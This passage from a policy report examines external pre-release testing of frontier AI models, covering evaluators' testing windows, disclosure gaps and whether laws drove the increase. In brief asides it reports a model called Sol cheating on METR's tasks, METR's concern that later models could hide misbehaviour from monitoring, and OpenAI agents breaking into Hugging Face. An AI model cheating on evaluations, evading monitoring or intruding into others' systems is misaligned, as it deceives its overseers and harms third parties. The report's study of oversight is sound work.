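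Sol's cheating makes METR's main measure, the time horizon, hard to interpret. A model's time horizon is how long a human would take to do a software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimated Sol's at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but considered neither figure robust. Its report doesn't give start or end dates for the testing, so readers cannot tell whether lack of time contributed to the problem.

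### The 2025 reports of shortened testing

In April 2025, days before OpenAI released o3, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had cut its safety testing from months to days. According to City AM's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, evaluators sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person testing a model at the time called the change reckless.

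According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved said tests were less thorough and had too few resources, and they blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI. They also complained that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, less capable models to see how dangerous they could become, and that it tested checkpoints instead of the finished models. A former technical employee called the use of checkpoints bad practice.

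OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. It said no standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The time METR had for testing partly supports the newspaper's account. METR had five business days with o1-preview and the same with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, which it received a week before release. But it had at least 15 days for o3, the model that OpenAI was about to launch. The comparison with GPT-4 is also uneven, because six months is roughly the whole period between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, when OpenAI's own staff and its recruited experts were all at work. Nobody has published how long ARC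 had. The whole process probably did get shorter, but the figures do not show that outside evaluators lost months of access, because there is no sign that they ever had that much.

OpenAI's own results for o1-preview weaken its defence of checkpoints. A near-final version solved 26.7 per cent of high-school hacking challenges, and the final version solved 43 per cent. OpenAI called the difference "nontrivial", although it rated the cyber risk as low for both. Automation can shorten routine tests, but it helps less when an evaluator, like Apollo, has to design a new experiment.

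### Longer, shorter or just different?

METR's testing windows at OpenAI are the best series for spotting a trend, because the evaluator and the developer stay the same. They lasted 5, 5, 10 to 15, 17 and 9 business days. The longest was for GPT-5, a new flagship, and the shorter one that followed was for an incremental model. OpenAI may simply have allowed more time for bigger launches, but five tests are too few to establish that.

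Anthropic's launches show no growth in evaluators' time before release. UK AISI had at most five business days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, six with Claude Opus 4.5 and three with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". Citing the *Financial Times*, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

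Chen lists only tests with an exact or approximate duration, and the missing figures could change the conclusion in either direction. Evaluators may be more likely to mention how long they had when it was too short, while companies may prefer to mention it when they gave generous time. Chen gives a duration for only two of the nine outside testers named for GPT-5, METR and Microsoft, and says only that Microsoft spent "several weeks" on the model.

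Companies reported longer windows when the Future of Life Institute asked for the longest continuous access they had given any outside evaluator before deployment. OpenAI reported more than two weeks and up to three, Google DeepMind more than three and up to five, and xAI more than five. xAI's answer would exceed the Code's 20 business days, and Google DeepMind's might. However, neither company named its testers, and the answers are maximums, so they are weak evidence of what a typical evaluator gets.

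OpenAI's answer seems slightly inconsistent with the fact that METR first received GPT-5 four weeks before its release. Either METR's access ended early or OpenAI counted only the time spent testing.

Staged launches also make "before release" harder to define. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and kept testing it during that preview. An evaluator who started then would have begun before the public release but after the partners had access.

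The published figures show that evaluators had well under 20 business days before several major launches, and that the longer window METR had for GPT-5 did not become its standard. The figures are too few and too unevenly disclosed to show whether the average window across all companies rose or fell.

### Testing before internal use

Some risks arise before public release, so testing for them needs to finish earlier. A model could speed up AI research or sabotage its developer's work while only the company's staff are using it, and thieves could steal it before launch. Unlike the outside tests xAI reported for Grok-4, OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 ended only after wide internal use had begun.

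METR stated this limitation in OpenAI's GPT-5 card. If it had found significant risks of this kind, the best time to act would already have passed when it received the model. A few more days before the public launch would not have solved this. METR recommended assessing such risks before or during training, with a margin for further development.

Developers can use models internally long before releasing them. In its Codex-Max report, METR allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had used similarly capable models internally 60 days before the release. The 60 days was METR's assumption, made before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. If it was right, OpenAI had been using such models for about 45 days when METR received its first checkpoint.

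METR tried to compensate by forecasting how capable later models would be. It estimated how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing, moved the starting point back by those 60 days and took the high end of the range. This gave a worst-case time horizon of about 13 and a half hours by April 2026. METR considered even 20 hours too short to pose the catastrophic risks it was studying, so it judged that OpenAI's next six months of models would be low-risk if the trend held. An assessment like this can cover a model before anyone has trained it, but a sudden technical breakthrough would invalidate it. The unreliable result for Sol in June 2026 makes it hard to check how accurate the forecast was.

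Some questions may be impossible to answer before launch, however much time evaluators get. METR wrote of Sol that if later models showed less bad behaviour, they might have become better at hiding it from OpenAI's monitoring. METR believes that ruling this out requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which a traditional pre-deployment evaluation does not provide. Apollo's four-month pilot at OpenAI covers training and internal use as well as testing, so its length does not depend on a single launch date.

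## Could the rise be better reporting instead of more testing?

A company may name more outside testers in its system card because more outsiders tested the model, or because it now mentions testers it would once have left out. The yearly counts measure what companies disclosed, so they are a good guide to how much outside testing took place only if companies disclosed roughly the same share of it each year.

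In the selected releases, named tests rose from two in 2023 to 19 in 2025. If the actual number of tests was the same in both years and only reporting improved, companies and evaluators disclosed at most about a tenth of the 2023 tests. Without GPT-5, which had nine testers, the share would be at most a fifth. That much secrecy is possible but seems unlikely, since OpenAI's GPT-4 card described work by both ARC and more than 50 individual experts.

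### Tests the public doesn't hear about

The largest known reporting gap is in government testing. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, gives a total of more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Public documents for the launches discussed so far name CAISI or its predecessor for only six: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 40 may include tests after release and repeated tests of one model. But an unreleased model usually has no system card, so a count by release misses tests of it. CAISI can also test in classified environments, and the government is unlikely to publish much of what it finds there.

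Some models were released without a card. Brundage and colleagues cite a press report that OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. Developers usually mention outside testers in these documents, so any outside testing of GPT-4.1 may have gone unreported.

Counting only named testers causes a different error. Brundage and colleagues write that it is typically unclear whether Google DeepMind's testers may discuss their work, or how rigorous that work is. If the company published their names, the count would rise even if testing had not increased.

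Secrecy can therefore make growth look smaller or larger than it was. The American institute did not exist when OpenAI released GPT-4, so all of its tests, published or not, are in addition to the testing outsiders were doing in early 2023.

### Tests that sound bigger than they were

Counts can also be too high, most easily when a company describes brief probing by recruited experts as external evaluation. OpenAI reported more than 50 such experts for GPT-4 and over 400 outside testers and experts for GPT-5. Comparing these totals would show an eightfold increase, but it would count a person who tried the model for a few hours the same as an organisation that tested it for weeks.

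An organisation named in a card may also have done less testing than the mention suggests. Brundage and colleagues list practical problems that evaluators face: very low limits on how fast they can query the model, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and updates partway through that invalidate earlier results. Overloaded providers sometimes substitute a weaker version without telling anyone. Public reports often omit details of method, so readers may never learn of these problems.

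### What evaluation reports leave out

The first version of *Audit Cards* scored 20 evaluation reports, dated October 2023 to February 2025, on how fully they covered nine items, giving 0, 1 or 2 for each. The reports came from developers as well as METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes. The scores do not reflect how well anyone carried out the tests. A revised version covers 24 reports.

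The reports scored highest for describing their limitations (an average of 1.30), what they tested (1.25) and how they tested it (1.15). They scored lowest for describing the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) and the integrity of the process (0.15), which covers how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Only seven of the 20 gave details such as the level of access, computing power or time available. Three covered selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, but these tended to describe the people hired to provide a human comparison, not the main evaluators. No report specified what changes to the model would make its findings out of date.

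These omissions make it hard to tell a thorough evaluation from a token one, but they do not show that companies or evaluators had something to hide. One expert told the researchers that evaluators leave out such details because they lack time or think the technical description is enough. Only two of the 21 governance frameworks in the study called for reports to cover evaluators' access and resources, and none of the six company policies did.

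The ten earliest reports averaged 0.87 out of 2 and the ten latest 0.86, which suggests that reporting was not improving quickly. The comparison is rough because the two groups come from different mixes of organisations. The sample also ends before o3 and GPT-5, when OpenAI's list of named testers grew fastest, so reporting may have improved later.

Google's paper on Gemini 1.5 had the highest score, 1.44. It got full marks for describing the evaluators, even though Google did not name the outside groups, because the scoring rewarded information about expertise and background. A count of named evaluators would miss those groups.

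### Disclosure has not grown across the board

If companies had simply become more open, they should also be reporting more about other subjects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and scored them on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the labour behind data and content moderation. Coverage was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time for environmental impact and bias. The paper's 2026 conference version compared these reports with 248 sources of evaluations published elsewhere, up from 183, and again found a decline.

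This is good evidence against a general growth in disclosure. It is weaker evidence about outside testing for severe risks, because Reuel and colleagues excluded joint reports with UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research from their figures. Those reports mostly concern other subjects, such as biosecurity.

Their interviews with developers also suggest how reporting on outside tests could have grown while other reporting shrank. Companies gave social-impact disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped them sell the product or comply with regulation. Naming a respected safety tester may do both, so a company could disclose more about its testers and less about its electricity use.

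*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a scorecard from the research centre Stanford CRFM, doesn't show a steady rise in openness either. The average score in 2025 was 41 out of 100, down 17 points from 2024 but four points higher than in 2023. The centre had made several criteria stricter and added four companies, including xAI, so some of the fall may come from these changes.

Better data on this may come from *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project by some of the same researchers to organise published evaluation results. It lists tracking the completeness of reporting over time as future work, but it will still cover only published results.

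### The break in January 2026

Since 1 January 2026, California has required large developers to state how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. Before then, a company that mentioned no outside test might have had none, or might have had one and not disclosed it. Now a company covered by the law has to say so if no outside evaluators were involved.

This makes counts from before and after that date hard to compare. A company that had used outside testers for years without reporting it could appear to start in 2026. A launch without outside testing would now be recorded as having none, whereas earlier researchers might have left it out for lack of information. That could lower the measured share of launches tested even if companies' behaviour stayed the same. The law requires companies to report the extent of outside involvement but not the testers'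 names, so it should affect a count of tested models more than a count of named testers.

The law probably changed reporting less at OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already naming evaluators, than it will at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The 2026 figures given earlier include no releases from the last three companies, so they can't show whether this difference exists.

Some companies may have changed their cards before 2026, since they had three months' notice after Newsom signed California's law, and EU documentation duties had begun in August 2025. It is still safest to treat 2023 to 2025 as one series and begin another in 2026. METR's list of its own reports has a similar break, even though California's duty falls on developers, because METR moved some of its work from model reports to company-wide risk assessments in 2026.

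All 19 named tests in the 2025 count were of models released before the California duty took effect, so the rise up to that point can't be a result of companies complying with it.

### Checking a card against the evaluator's report

A reader can check a system card by looking for a separate publication from each evaluator it names, then comparing the model version, dates, test conditions and findings in the two documents.

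The testers' own reports support OpenAI's account of the outside testing of GPT-5. OpenAI's card describes METR's evaluation, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a partnership report dated 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. The two accounts also agree on the overall length of the work. Irregular published its own report on GPT-5's cyber capabilities the same day. OpenAI reviews such reports before publication, so the match is stronger evidence that the tests took place than that nothing important is missing.

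OpenAI and METR agree that METR tested o3 before release. They disagree about how long the testing took, but that doesn't affect a count of tests.

The o1 card shows why a reader should consult both documents even when they don't conflict. OpenAI left out the American and British institutes' results, but the institutes published their own report the same month. *Audit Cards* scored the institutes' report 1.25 for thoroughness and OpenAI's card 0.89.

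Gemini 2.5 Pro can't be checked this way because Google DeepMind named no testers. METR names Amazon among its past partners in pilot risk assessments, and Amazon published its own evaluation of severe risks from its Nova Premier model in July 2025. But METR lists no report on any Amazon model, so Amazon's account can't be compared with one from METR.

### How much of the rise is real?

Testing by government institutes is the most certain part of the rise. UK AISI began testing in November 2023, and its American counterpart was also set up after GPT-4's release. Both later tested o1, o3 and GPT-5. A change in OpenAI's reporting could not explain this increase, because neither institute existed in time to have run unreported tests on GPT-4 before its release.

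METR's return to OpenAI's launches also looks real, given its five same-day reports. The 17-month gap before its report on GPT-4o could in principle have been a gap only in publication, not in testing. But the 2024 tally, which looked for signs of special access during that period, found none for METR.

The size of the increase is less certain. An earlier card might have counted the work of Microsoft and the two groups that attacked GPT-5's safeguards as general red teaming, so it is safer to compare GPT-4's one evaluator with GPT-5's other six than with all nine. Anthropic's use of the two institutes is also a real addition since 2023, but Anthropic's total is harder to establish because the published information varies so much between models.

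The evidence does not support a similar claim about the whole industry. Google DeepMind reported testing by unnamed outside groups for Gemini 1.0 in 2023 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, so the amount of testing could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. Meta and xAI provide even less to compare. The average number of named tests per release rose from 1.0 to 3.2, but this mostly reflects OpenAI's releases, and GPT-5 has a large effect on the average.

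Brundage and colleagues judge, partly from direct experience, that outside assessment has grown significantly in recent years. Some of them work for evaluators, so they would know about tests that never became public, but they also have an interest in the field's growth. They add that, by some analyses, the quality of reporting has declined. If they are right on both points, companies have been doing more outside testing and reporting it less well, which is the opposite of what the objection claims.

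## Do the changes follow the legislative calendar?

The number of outside tests does not closely follow the dates of laws. OpenAI and Anthropic brought in more evaluators before any law required it, and kept doing so after Governor Newsom vetoed one American measure and President Trump revoked another. Companies' written policies follow the calendar more closely. Several developers rewrote theirs within weeks or months of a new rule, but they promise very little outside testing in the new versions.

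### What preparation for a law would look like

If a company starts testing because a law is coming, the change should appear after lawmakers adopt the law and before it takes effect. The change should also match what the law requires, such as published documents or contracts with auditors, and be largest at the companies the law covers. A change that began before the bill, or that continues after the bill has failed, needs at least one other explanation.

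| Measure | Period | What preparation should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | More reporting of companies' own tests, and less after the revocation |
| SB 1047 | August to September 2024 | Safety protocols and talks with auditors, ending after the veto |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 to August 2026 | Outside evaluators for each of four risks, with roughly 20 business days, at companies that signed |
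| SB 53 | September 2025 to January 2026 | Published frameworks, and statements about outsiders' involvement |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 to January 2028 | Auditors, and documents for them to check |

Only the Code commits companies to outside tests before release. Under the other four measures, any extra tests would be a side effect. For instance, a company that will soon have to publish how much outsiders were involved may arrange outside tests so that it has some to report.

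### The executive order and its revocation

President Trump revoked President Biden's order in January 2025. If the order had been sustaining outside testing, there should have been less testing that spring.

Outside testing increased between the revocation and the start of the EU's duties on 2 August 2025. In that period, OpenAI and Anthropic released models with seven named outside tests in total, compared with eight in the whole of 2024. METR also had access to o3 for at least twice as long as it had to GPT-4.5, and OpenAI let assessors test the final launch candidate of o3.

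The timing of the changes doesn't match the start of the order either. METR published no report on any developer's model for nine months after Biden signed it, and the 2024 tally of outside evaluations lists almost none from that period.

One event did fit the theory's prediction. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. But the fit is loose, because the order had required reports to the government, not to the public.

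This reverse test has two weaknesses. The order's computing threshold was high, so it may have covered few of the models released in 2024. The EU had also already adopted its AI Act, so companies still had a legal reason to prepare once the order no longer applied.

### The debate on SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* reports that SB 1047 faced months of fierce industry opposition, and that critics argued its shutdown and audit requirements would stifle innovation.

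METR's reports resumed that August after a gap of 17 months, but the first, on GPT-4o, came out on 7 August, so METR had done the work before the final vote. The only major launch in the record between the vote and the veto was o1-preview, which METR tested for five business days.

After the veto, OpenAI let the American and British institutes test o1, and the number of outside testers for its flagship models kept rising until GPT-5. Evaluators' access changed little in 2024, before or after the veto.

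Companies might also have tested voluntarily to persuade legislators that no law was necessary. The veto should have weakened that motive too, but not eliminated it, because Newsom convened experts whose report led to the next bill.

### From the Code to its enforcement

GPT-5 is the launch that best fits preparation for European law. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, the day the Commission published the Code, and sent OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, the day before the Act's duties began. OpenAI released the model on 7 August.

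OpenAI almost certainly did not arrange METR's access in response to a text published the same day, although it could have been responding to earlier drafts. It had already been working with METR on its launches for about a year. The release date also suggests that EU law was not OpenAI's main concern. Models already on the market on 2 August got two more years to comply, so a company trying to limit its duties had a good reason to launch GPT-5 a week earlier.

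Outside testing does not appear to have increased over the following year, as enforcement approached. METR had about half as long with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as with GPT-5, and UK AISI had less time with Claude Opus 4.6 than with Claude Opus 4.5. These reductions came just as the Code's example of 20 days became relevant, though its exception for models "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one might excuse some of them. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released a month after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, apparently had no more outside testers than GPT-5.

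Harmful manipulation is a good test case because it is the only risk in the Code that none of the established private evaluators specialises in. A company preparing for the Code would have had to find or fund someone new. But the reported work of the five evaluators named for Astra covers cyberattack, biology, deception and safeguards, not how well the model can manipulate people. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with the Code, calls the company's approach to manipulation exploratory. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing before release.

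Outside testing did become deeper during the year. In February and March 2026, METR studied the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its study went beyond what the Code requires in some respects, and Meta took part despite having refused to sign the Code. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., April 2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme. Because the review examined an argument, this report does not count it as a test of the model.

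Comparing the companies also gives little support to the idea that the Code drove the changes. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Meta, which had not signed the Code, rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter and summer editions. xAI, which had signed the safety chapter, fell from fourth to seventh, and the French company Mistral came last of nine. The grades cover much more than outside testing, and the Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs. Still, if signing had a strong effect, xAI should have risen and Meta should have fallen.

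The main reason for caution is that signatories send their full Model Reports to the AI Office, not the public, so some may have used outside evaluators whom only the Commission knows about.

### SB 53 from signature to January 2026

Newsom signed SB 53 three months before it took effect, and the law led companies to publish the kind of document it required. On 19 December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out such plans. OpenAI published its equivalent on 28 May 2026, nearly five months after the law took effect, although its older safety framework had been public throughout.

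Testing showed no similar change. In those three months METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and UK AISI and its American counterpart tested Claude Opus 4.5. Each had tested earlier models from the same company. METR published no partnership report on GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2. UK AISI had access for three days to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released five weeks after the law took effect.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required developers to publish how much time outside evaluators had before release, but lawmakers dropped that clause before Newsom signed the law. OpenAI and METR had already disclosed the testing window for o1-preview in 2024, and METR published its day-by-day log for Codex-Max two months after the signing. This timing suggests that the expected requirement was not the only reason for disclosing testing windows.

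### The Illinois audit duty

SB 315 passed the Illinois House on 27 May 2026, and Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Companies don't need an auditor until January 2028. Two months after the signing, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded assessments, which resemble an audit more than earlier tests did. Anthropic also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, which is close to the Illinois rule on auditors' financial interests.

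But the change had begun earlier. METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in autumn 2025 and placed a staff member inside the company in March 2026. On 29 April, four weeks before the House vote, Anthropic changed its safety policy to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic may have known by then that an audit bill was coming, since California and New York had both considered audits in 2025.

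OpenAI's first embedded assessment came after the signing, but it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. When OpenAI announced its four pilots in November, it cited the White House Accord. The pilots also don't match what Illinois requires, because they examine particular risks and safeguards, whereas the Illinois auditor must check whether the company complies with the law.

The law firm Cooley advises companies to start preparing well before 2028 by building governance structures that an auditor can examine, keeping consistent records of evaluations and incidents, and deciding how legal privilege will apply. Companies would do nearly all of this out of public view, so it is too early to say that they are not preparing.

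### How the frameworks word outside testing

Google DeepMind has published at least four versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The first, from May 2024, provided for involving external parties "where appropriate". Version 2.0, from February 2025, kept the phrase. Version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, changed it to "where required or appropriate".

Google added the words "required or" to its promise about outside testing ten weeks after the Commission published the Code and one week before Newsom signed SB 53. This is the clearest effect of legislation on any developer's promise about outside testing, but the words commit Google only to what a law would require anyway.

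Version 3.0 shows European influence elsewhere too. It added harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four risks, which was not among the risks in version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025). It also provides for a new risk assessment when the reasons for accepting a model's risks have been "materially undermined", a phrase OpenAI later used when describing its own EU duties.

The passage on external evaluators in Google's Frontier Safety Framework hardly got stronger. In version 2.0, Google "may use additional external evaluators" if it needs their expertise to judge how close a model is to a dangerous level of capability. In versions 3.0 and 3.1 (2026), external evaluations are among the evidence Google reviews "as appropriate". Neither wording commits Google to any outside test. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, found that the framework still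 relied on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

OpenAI's wording became weaker. In its voluntary Preparedness Framework of April 2025, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, OpenAI promises independent evaluations by third parties "when available and feasible". In the later Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", possibly including independent evaluators. This wording does not oblige OpenAI to seek outside input, whereas an outsider could at least try to check the earlier promise by asking whether a qualified evaluator was available and whether OpenAI used one.

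OpenAI has designated the weaker document as its framework under Californian law. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic divided its documents the same way in December 2025, when it announced that it would use its compliance framework to comply with SB 53 and keep its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

SB 53 may have encouraged this. A company can be fined for failing to follow its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Every firm promise in the framework adds legal risk, so a careful lawyer would move it elsewhere or write "may". But companies wrote vaguely before they faced any such penalty. Google, for example, wrote "where appropriate" in 2024. OpenAI's document is also only the public summary of its EU framework, so the version the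 AI Office sees may be firmer. And a company that signed the Code has promised to use outside evaluators, a promise that holds whatever its summary says.

Anthropic's voluntary policy, like Google's, provides for outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, adds that the company will "aim" to have independent outsiders review its risk reports, and the July 2026 version keeps that wording. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle and writes that the change from the previous version broke promises many people had relied on.

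"As appropriate" and "when available and feasible" let the developer decide when to use outside testers without explaining its decision, so it could use nine or none under the same policy. The wording is defensible, since a minor update may not need an outside test and good evaluators are scarce.

Audits got even less attention in the frameworks that the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared in November 2025. One recommended independent validation of risk assessments, another required outside audits of security controls for its more capable models, and at least one did not mention audits.

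The dates of the frameworks suggest that companies were responding to the law. The Future of Life Institute (2025) dates Meta's version to 14 July 2025, four days after the Code, and xAI's to 20 August. OpenAI had updated its framework in April and Anthropic in May, before the final Code existed. According to the institute's 2026 index, all five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but some still lacked measurable thresholds and independent audits. Over a similar period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits.

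### What companies said about the bills

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. Earlier that month lawmakers had removed the section on outside audits, according to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*. A September analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists Anthropic as a supporter of the bill and several industry groups as opponents, though some of these groups would have accepted an amended version.

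In December Anthropic described its compliance framework as largely an evolution of practices it had followed for years. Its separate page on voluntary commitments lists testing by UK AISI, CAISI and METR. These statements are not neutral evidence, because companies like to take credit for good conduct, but the dates support them. All three organisations had tested Anthropic's models before SB 53 took effect.

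Anthropic also argued that without SB 53, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. If so, the law would work by preventing a decline. The number of tests could then stay flat, and a comparison of dates would miss the law's effect.

The industry was divided over audits. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that New York's legislature had passed an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but negotiators removed it after months of heavy industry influence. In Illinois, the trade group TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 throughout and that it passed the House 110 to 0. Lawmakers also amended the bill to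 address concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets.

OpenAI's position had shifted. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that the company had earlier backed an Illinois bill that would have limited AI developers' liability for catastrophic harm. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, later called that blanket support an oversight and said OpenAI had never supported the liability shield. After Pritzker signed SB 315, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) named independent audits as one of three core elements that state laws should share, and argued that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. OpenAI therefore endorsed state-required audits of whether it follows its rules, but not state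 testing of its models.

Anthropic had given METR internal access before the Illinois vote, so an audit duty would have been easier for it to meet than for a rival starting from nothing. Its support for the bill therefore does not show that the bill changed its behaviour.

### Did the laws copy existing practice?

In several cases, company practice clearly shaped the law. Stelling and colleagues trace the twelve safety frameworks they studied to a 2024 summit in Seoul, where companies made voluntary commitments, though Anthropic had published its first framework in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Singer and colleagues write that California's law then inspired the laws in New York and Illinois.

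Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, said lawmakers kept the bill's audit requirement because they found an existing "robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms and large accounting firms able to do the work. Companies' earlier voluntary use of outside evaluators may therefore have made the requirement easier to pass.

A match between law and practice is hard to interpret, because if a law requires what the leading companies already do, they will appear to comply early without having changed anything. The companies that lagged before the law are a better test of whether it changed practice. Among them, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have named almost no new evaluators since 2023.

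Laws and company policies can also influence each other. Version 3.1 of Google's framework cites the document Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53 among the works that informed it.

### How far the dates can be trusted

The number of launches is very small. OpenAI and Anthropic made about four major launches between the signing of SB 53 and its start, and GPT-5 alone accounts for a large share of the tests counted for 2025. If OpenAI had released it two weeks earlier, most of that year's tests would fall before the EU's duties began instead of after. Companies choose release dates mainly for commercial and technical reasons, which have little to do with how they test.

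Some events also overlap. The EU's AI Act entered into force in the same month that California's legislature passed SB 1047. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were active from 26 June to 13 July 2026, and Pritzker signed SB 315 in the middle of that period, so nobody can use dates alone to separate the law's effects from the incident's.

Comparing the changes with the legislative calendar would not show whether a company was acting on a vague expectation of regulation. A company might have believed since 2023 that some government would eventually require outside testing, and started building relationships with evaluators without any particular bill in mind. Internal emails or contracts might show this, but none of the published excerpts from OpenAI's contracts gives a law as the reason for the testing.

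### The case for legal anticipation, and the case against

The best argument that companies expanded testing in anticipation of the law rests on the AI Act as a whole rather than the Code. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, and its duties began in August 2025. In those 14 months, METR resumed its reports, its testing windows at OpenAI grew from 5 business days to 17, and the number of named testers for an OpenAI flagship rose from two to nine. Growth stopped after the duties began, as it might if companies had been working towards that deadline. Using respected outside testers would also help a company show that its evaluations met the Act's "state of the art" standard. Google's new wording and the compliance frameworks show that lawyers were reading these laws closely.

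The Act also applies to Google, Meta and xAI, but their published documents show no comparable rise, which makes this argument much weaker. The argument also doesn't easily explain why testing windows shrank once the duties began, since a company that had prepared for a lasting obligation would probably have kept to the standard it had reached.

The case against the view that companies were anticipating legislation is that outside testing began in 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI faced no law requiring it, and grew after both the veto and the revocation. The companies that did most of the testing describe the laws as formalising what they already did. In the policies they wrote specifically for those laws, they promised less outside testing than they were already doing. In September 2026, when the Code was in place and the Commission could issue fines under the Act, Anthropic reportedly declined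 to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. This may not have broken any commitment, since other evaluators may have tested the model, but Anthropic evidently still regarded giving the institute access as voluntary.

On balance, the laws explain the timing and content of companies' documents much better than they explain the amount of testing. They may have reinforced outside testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already adopted it, but there is little sign that the laws spread it to companies that had not.

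## How much came from government requests without legal force?

Government requests explain part of the rise in outside testing. UK AISI and its American counterpart ran five of the 19 named tests in the selected releases of 2025, though no law required companies to let either institute test their models. Requests worked best when an institute with its own testers reached an agreement with a company that already allowed outside testing. Companies' broader summit pledges had little visible effect on Meta and xAI.

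### The pledges of 2023

At the White House on 21 July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, voluntarily committed to internal and external red-teaming of new models, covering biological and cyber risks among others. Eight more companies joined in September. The commitment applied only to models more powerful than any then available. Each company could choose its own outside testers, so recruited experts of the kind OpenAI had used for GPT-4 would have satisfied it.

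OpenAI and Anthropic had therefore already done what the White House asked for. The commitments also brought no visible increase in outside testing, since METR published nothing on any developer's model for more than a year afterwards.

The British government wanted its own testers to have access to AI models. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. On 2 November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, a group of governments and companies that included Meta and xAI backed a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit. The same week, the United States announced its own institute within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Neither institute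 could compel a company to give it access to a model.

### Had companies promised UK AISI access?

In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading companies had not let UK AISI test their models before release. Google DeepMind had given some access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

The companies had probably not made a promise as specific as the one critics accused them of breaking. Sunak had announced the access on their behalf, and "early or priority" could mean fast access to a model that was already public. The Bletchley statement was the chair's summary of a discussion. It described a shared plan for testing but did not commit any named company to give a particular institute each new model by a particular date.

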